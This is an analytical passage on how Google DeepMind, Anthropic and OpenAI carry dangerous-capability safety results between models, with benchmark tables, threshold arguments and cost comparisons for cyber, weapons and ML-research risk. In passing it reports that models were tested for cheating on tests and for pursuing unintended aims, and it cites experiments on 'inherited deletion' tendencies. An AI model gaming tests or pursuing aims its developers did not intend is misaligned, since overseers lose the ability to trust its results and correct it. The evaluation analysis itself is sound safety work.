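| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 44.4 | 40.2 | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 77.1 | 72.1 | – |
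| MRCR v2, 128,000 tokens | Finding details in long texts | 84.9 | 77.3 | 91.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming tasks | 54.2 | 55.1 | 58.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 70.3 (May), 73.8 (July) | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| MCP Atlas | Tasks with many tool calls | 78.2 | 83.6 | – |
| Finance Agent v2 | Financial analysis | 43.0 | 57.9 | – |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software projects | 12 | 37 | 49 |
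| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering | 42.6 | 49.7 | 63.9 |

In the May card, 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro in ten of the 13 possible comparisons. It lost the other three, which covered expert questions, puzzles and long texts. This is roughly the pattern we would expect, based on distillation research, from a small model with a lot of agent training, although Google doesn't describe how it trained the model.

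By July, 3.6 Flash was ahead of 3.1 Pro in all ten comparisons in its card. Google had dropped Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2, two benchmarks on which 3.5 Flash had trailed. In the card, Google still calls 3.1 Pro the "most generally capable model" at the time, which may be true, though nothing in the published table supports it.

The smaller differences are not very reliable. Google reported a Terminal-Bench score of 70.3% for 3.1 Pro in May and 73.8% in July, naming the same scaffold both times. The higher score cut 3.5 Flash's lead from 5.9 points to 2.4, though Google had announced no change to either model.

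3.6 Flash led 3.1 Pro by less than 5 points on SWE-Bench Pro, but it succeeded four times as often on the long projects in DeepSWE (49% against 12%). Errors that compound over many steps could produce this difference. If a project took 50 independent steps and any error were fatal, those rates would correspond to 98.6% and 95.8% accuracy per step. The same effect could appear in a full network attack, which is also a long task.

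The large models had fallen short on long attacks. Gemini 3 Pro could do nearly all of the single steps but none of the complete attacks, so its cyber result was a poor basis for judging a successor that had improved mainly at long agent tasks. Google tested the Flash models directly and reports that both stayed below the critical level for cyber, but it gives no scores for either.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) describes a model for which the inference was much easier. Flash-Lite matched 3.1 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro (54.2%) but was well behind it on Terminal-Bench (54.0%) and long texts. Of the tests that also appear in the July table for 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite scored higher only on GDPVal-AA, which measures office work. The card mentions no extra cyber tests, and a 20-point deficit in command-line work is a decent reason for leaving them out.

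### Whether the increase was material

Google's framework covers machine-learning research as well as weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. On MLE-Bench, which measures skill at machine-learning engineering, 3.6 Flash scored 21 points higher than 3.1 Pro, an increase of about 50%. Taken literally, the claim that there was no material increase in the framework's areas is hard to reconcile with Google's own table.

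There is a good defence of the decision, though, and it starts from what Google DeepMind calls a "safety buffer". The company sets each alert threshold far enough below the critical level that a model under the alert should not be followed by one above the critical level before the next regular round of testing. If A is the alert threshold, t the critical level and d the most that a new model could have gained, the argument is

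R(3.1 Pro) < A and A + d < t, so R(3.6 Flash) < t

This argument holds even if Flash is considerably stronger than Pro, as long as the gain is smaller than the buffer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert in every area except cyber, where Google ran additional tests. On this reading, "material" means large enough to use up the buffer.

Three other points support Google's case on machine-learning research. First, the critical level is very high. To reach it, a model must be able to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost, or must have already sped up AI progress substantially. Second, Google says it can judge this risk partly from its own research, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into such work than it does. If a Flash model were doing the work of whole research teams, Google's staff would presumably notice. Third, the RE-Bench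 result for 3.1 Pro came from Deep Think mode. The benchmark tables list 3.1 Pro without that mode, so they may overstate how far Flash had moved beyond the set-up Google tested.

The defence depends on the size of the buffer, which outsiders can't check. If 3.6 Flash had improved on RE-Bench in the same proportion as on MLE-Bench, it would have scored about 1.9. Scores on the two benchmarks may not rise together, but without a published alert level, nobody outside Google can tell whether 1.9 would have mattered. The buffer also has to be large enough to cover progress until the next full test. In the six months between the full assessments of 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash, the best Gemini score on DeepSWE in Google's tables rose from 12% to 65%.

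Biology is harder to judge from outside. Neither the May card nor the July card lists a biology benchmark, so readers must rely on Google's statement that the Flash models had not improved in that field.

The conclusion that 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash were below the critical levels was better supported than the sentence Google used to justify it. Google could have said that both models had improved a lot at agent work, including machine-learning engineering, and then explained why the conclusion still held. Whether a model has improved and whether it has reached a critical level are separate questions in Google's framework, but the model cards merge them.

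### The direct assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash

In August, Google stopped relying on 3.1 Pro's results. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports a full assessment of the new model under the April 2026 version of the framework. The card doesn't give a reason for the change. One likely reason is that Google had no newer large model to test first. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reported in July that the planned Gemini 3.5 Pro was still delayed.

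| Area | Alert threshold | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Reached | Not reached |
| Cyberattacks | Reached | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Not reached | Not reached |
| Machine-learning research | Not reached | Not reached |

In a new weapons result, experts who questioned the model found a modest uplift over the web, and some obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios tested. Google still placed the model below the critical level, because average scores were modest and an expert had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details. Google also ruled out the lower tracked level with "reasonable confidence".

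The August result makes Google's earlier claim that 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash were unlikely to reach a critical level more credible. Gemini 3.7 Flash did not reach one either, and it scored higher than 3.6 Flash on every benchmark in its card except a test of reading charts, so 3.6 Flash is very probably below the critical levels too. This is the upper-bound inference applied to an earlier model. It also works for machine-learning research, where Google DeepMind found that 3.7 Flash could complete individual coding tasks but could not combine them into a research project without human help.

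The alert for weapons doesn't refute the earlier claim either. On the two biology benchmarks in the card, 3.7 Flash gained about 6 points on practical research tasks and 2 to 7 points on bioinformatics problems, so it may have crossed the alert threshold only with this update. Changes in Google's method could also have contributed. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an alert threshold for weapons in 2025, but the stronger Gemini 3 Pro did not, because Google had revised its framework. Comparing alerts across versions of the framework is therefore unreliable.

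The August result does not show when the Flash models first reached the alert threshold. Google mentions no weapons tests on 3.5 Flash or 3.6 Flash, so either might have crossed it in May or July without anyone noticing. Google must examine a model more closely and plan a response when it reaches an alert, so missing one for two or three months would have reduced the early warning that the threshold is meant to provide. The practical harm was probably small, because Google was already applying safeguards in this area as a precaution.

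### From 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash

Gemini 3.8 Flash followed three weeks later, and Google DeepMind went back to carrying results over. It cited the assessment of 3.7 Flash and found no material increase in the framework's areas. The card mentions no additional cyber tests.

This is the weakest inference in the series. In May and July, Google had run extra cyber tests because earlier models had reached the cyber alert threshold. Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the alert thresholds for both cyber and weapons. The safety-buffer argument assumes that the reference model is below the alert threshold, so it no longer applies once the model is above it.

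The training of 3.8 Flash is a further reason for doubt. Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* reports that Google attributes the model's gains in coding and reasoning partly to rigorous training in cybersecurity. This claim may be unreliable, because Vellum sells AI tools and is repeating Google's marketing. If it is true, Google trained the new model in the field where the reference model was closest to the limit.

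However, three weeks is a short time. Google also says its "assessments have shown" no material increase, and those assessments may have included automated cyber tests that the card doesn't list. Google offers a separate cyber version of the model only to vetted defenders, which suggests that it takes the risk seriously. But it could have settled the question by naming the tests and their results in one sentence, as it did for 3.5 Flash.

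Safeguards need their own test because they can get worse between two models that the developer considers equivalent in dangerous capability. In an automated check across languages, reported in the same card, 3.8 Flash broke Google's content policies more often than 3.7 Flash, by 5.4 percentage points. Google says that a manual review found the flagged answers to be overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious.

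### Distillation in the Gemini 3 family

None of the six small-model cards mentions distillation. Both 3.5 Flash and its reference model, 3.1 Pro, derive from 3 Pro, but Google doesn't say that either was distilled from the other.

Google discloses more about one step in the training of the larger model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind did the supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces written by other reasoning models. This is distillation in the broad sense, so the reference model is itself partly a student, though Google doesn't name the teachers. Models distilled from other distilled models are probably common in current model families.

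Google therefore can't justify carrying results over by arguing that the teacher sets a ceiling on the distilled model's capabilities, and to its credit it doesn't try. For the later Flash models, it relies entirely on comparing capabilities.

### Claude Haiku 4.5 and later Claude models

Anthropic took a different approach in October 2025 with Claude Haiku 4.5, which the company's *System Card* (2025) describes as a small, fast model that is particularly good at coding and operating a computer. Anthropic tested the model itself for its potential to help produce dangerous weapons, and also tested its safeguards, its alignment and its tendency to cheat on tests. It then released Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2, its ordinary level of safeguards. The larger Sonnet 4.5, released a few weeks earlier, had the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

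Anthropic could justify lighter safeguards for Haiku 4.5 only by testing it directly, because carrying over the result from the larger Sonnet 4.5 would have put Haiku under ASL-3 as well. Anthropic had been in the same position in May with Sonnet 4 and the larger Opus 4. xAI also tested its small model, Grok 4 Fast, directly.

Anthropic has since made more use of comparisons. On its Transparency Hub, it states together that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 "on most of our tests" and that Opus 5.5 had not reached the higher risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomous research. The word "most" implies that Sonnet 5.5 did as well or better on some tests. Whether that matters depends on which tests they were and how far Opus 5.5 was below the thresholds.

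Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly compares the model with Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model at the time, and finds Opus 5 no more capable overall. Anthropic had judged the alignment risk from Fable 5 (the risk that it would pursue aims its developers didn't intend) to be very low. Before extending that judgement to Opus 5, Anthropic checked Opus 5 for new alignment problems. This was sensible because a weaker model can still have worse tendencies, as the experiments on inherited deletion showed.

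Anthropic chose the cyber safeguards for Claude Sonnet 5 by comparing it with larger models. It judged Sonnet 5 much less capable at hacking than Mythos 5 and somewhat less capable than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so it gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on the two Opus models. This is cautious, because those safeguards were designed for stronger models. Anthropic added that it had not optimised Sonnet 5 for cyber tasks and that any hacking skill probably came from its general ability. It was right to disclose this, because a comparison of overall strength is much more reliable for a model with no special training in the field. Anthropic also reported four cyber evaluations of Sonnet 5 instead of relying on the comparison alone.

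### OpenAI's mini, Instant and Pro models

OpenAI's models differ in more than size. The GPT-5 system card concentrates on the two main models, one quick and one that reasons at length, and puts most results for the mini and nano versions in an appendix. Readers can therefore look up a small model's scores, which is more useful than having only an assurance that it is weaker.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant, one of its fast models for everyday use, as High. A developer that assumed its fast models were always a level below its best ones would have applied weaker safeguards.

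OpenAI has carried results in the opposite direction, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same underlying model but does more computation in parallel before it answers. The website 4o4-ai quotes OpenAI as saying that it generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI still evaluates Pro separately in some cases.

The upper-bound inference applies results from a stronger model to a weaker one, but here OpenAI tested the weaker set-up, GPT-5.5, and applied the results to the stronger one, Pro. The weights are identical, so Pro has no knowledge that GPT-5.5 lacks, but extra attempts can greatly raise the success rate. The model in the earlier example had an upper bound of 14% against a threshold of 20%. If a Pro version of it made eight independent attempts and always picked a correct one when there was one, its success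 rate could reach 70%. If its selection step instead accepted 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the rate would be about 51%, still far above the threshold. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how Pro combines its attempts, but the example shows that identical weights aren't enough to justify applying GPT-5.5's results to Pro.

Google's tests of Deep Think give mixed evidence on whether results from one mode apply to the other. When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on cyber tasks with and without Deep Think, the extra computation revealed no higher capability and made the model considerably less cost-effective. That supports treating the two modes alike, at least for hacking. In the weapons area, however, Deep Think was the first Gemini 2.5 model to reach the alert threshold, ahead of the ordinary 2.5 Pro. Google at first could not rule out that Deep Think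 had reached the critical level. A developer that had tested only 2.5 Pro as a proxy might have missed this. Google's practice of testing mainly in the stronger mode is safer because the results also cover the weaker mode.

GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, and the gaps between them depend heavily on the task. Google published scores for the two smaller ones to compare them with its own models. Terra scored 69.6% on DeepSWE and 87.4% on Terminal-Bench, while Luna scored 67% and 84.7%. Luna, at half the price per token, matched Terra on office work but was 19 points behind on long texts. Google took these figures from different months, so small differences mean little. Still, anyone applying Terra's result to Luna would have to treat the two as practically equal in agent work. Luna's weakness with long texts offers little protection, since an attacker can often split the material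 into shorter pieces.

Kassianik and colleagues found that Sol's refusals pushed its hacking score far below Luna's, which is a problem for outsiders who use Sol as the reference for Luna. OpenAI can avoid this problem by testing versions that rarely refuse, but customers and academics usually can't.

### Small models released since October 2026

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October 2026. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* gives Anthropic's own figures. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder version of the command-line test, Haiku 5.5 scored 39.2%, against zero for Haiku 4.5 and 70.6% for Sonnet 5.5. On a computer-use test it scored 72.4%, against 15.7% for Haiku 4.5 and 83.9% for Sonnet 5.5. A safety result for Haiku 4.5 could therefore not be relied on for its successor, although the two models share the Haiku name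 and the same place in the product range.

Anthropic chose Haiku 5.5's safeguards separately for each field. In biology, they are the same as those for Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5. In cybersecurity, they are stricter than Haiku 4.5's but looser than those of other recent Claude models. They allow more defensive work than Sonnet 5.5's but still block penetration testing, in which a tester breaks into a system to find its weaknesses. Choosing safeguards by field fits the evidence on distillation and size better than a single judgment about the whole model would.

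Haiku 5.5's low price complicates the cyber comparison. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, lists it at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and at five times that for longer prompts. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Haiku 5.5, its third AI model in a month* gives $2 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet therefore costs 20 times as much per token on short prompts and four times as much on long ones. With success rates of 39.2% for Haiku and 70.6% for Sonnet, the break-even price ratio from the earlier formula is about 2.5. If attempts were independent, the two models used similar numbers of tokens and the user could recognise a success, Haiku would give a better chance of success for the same money in both price bands. Real attempts are less independent, but the price gap is wide enough that a cyber assessment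 of Haiku should include a comparison at equal cost.

Google's newest small models have made it harder to choose a reference model. In November, Google replaced 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. According to UA.News' *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen to replace Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Hydrogen in its most intensive mode scored 54 on a composite index of general ability, while Argon, a larger Gemini 4 model, scored 50. Google still recommends Argon and another large model, Carbon, for long tasks and security work, so Hydrogen's higher score doesn't mean it is better at hacking. But because of that score, Google can't use the simple argument for Hydrogen that it made for 3 Flash in December 2025.

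Gemini 4 Neon, which sits between Hydrogen and Carbon in the range, raises the same difficulty. Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed* reports Google's claim that Neon costs 60% less than Carbon, runs three times as fast, and matched or exceeded it in overall quality in early tests. If Neon also matches or exceeds Carbon in the risky fields, Carbon's results can cover Neon only if Carbon was far below the thresholds. Otherwise Google would do better to test Neon in full and carry its results over to Carbon, as long as it also tests Carbon on the long tasks and security work it recommends Carbon for.
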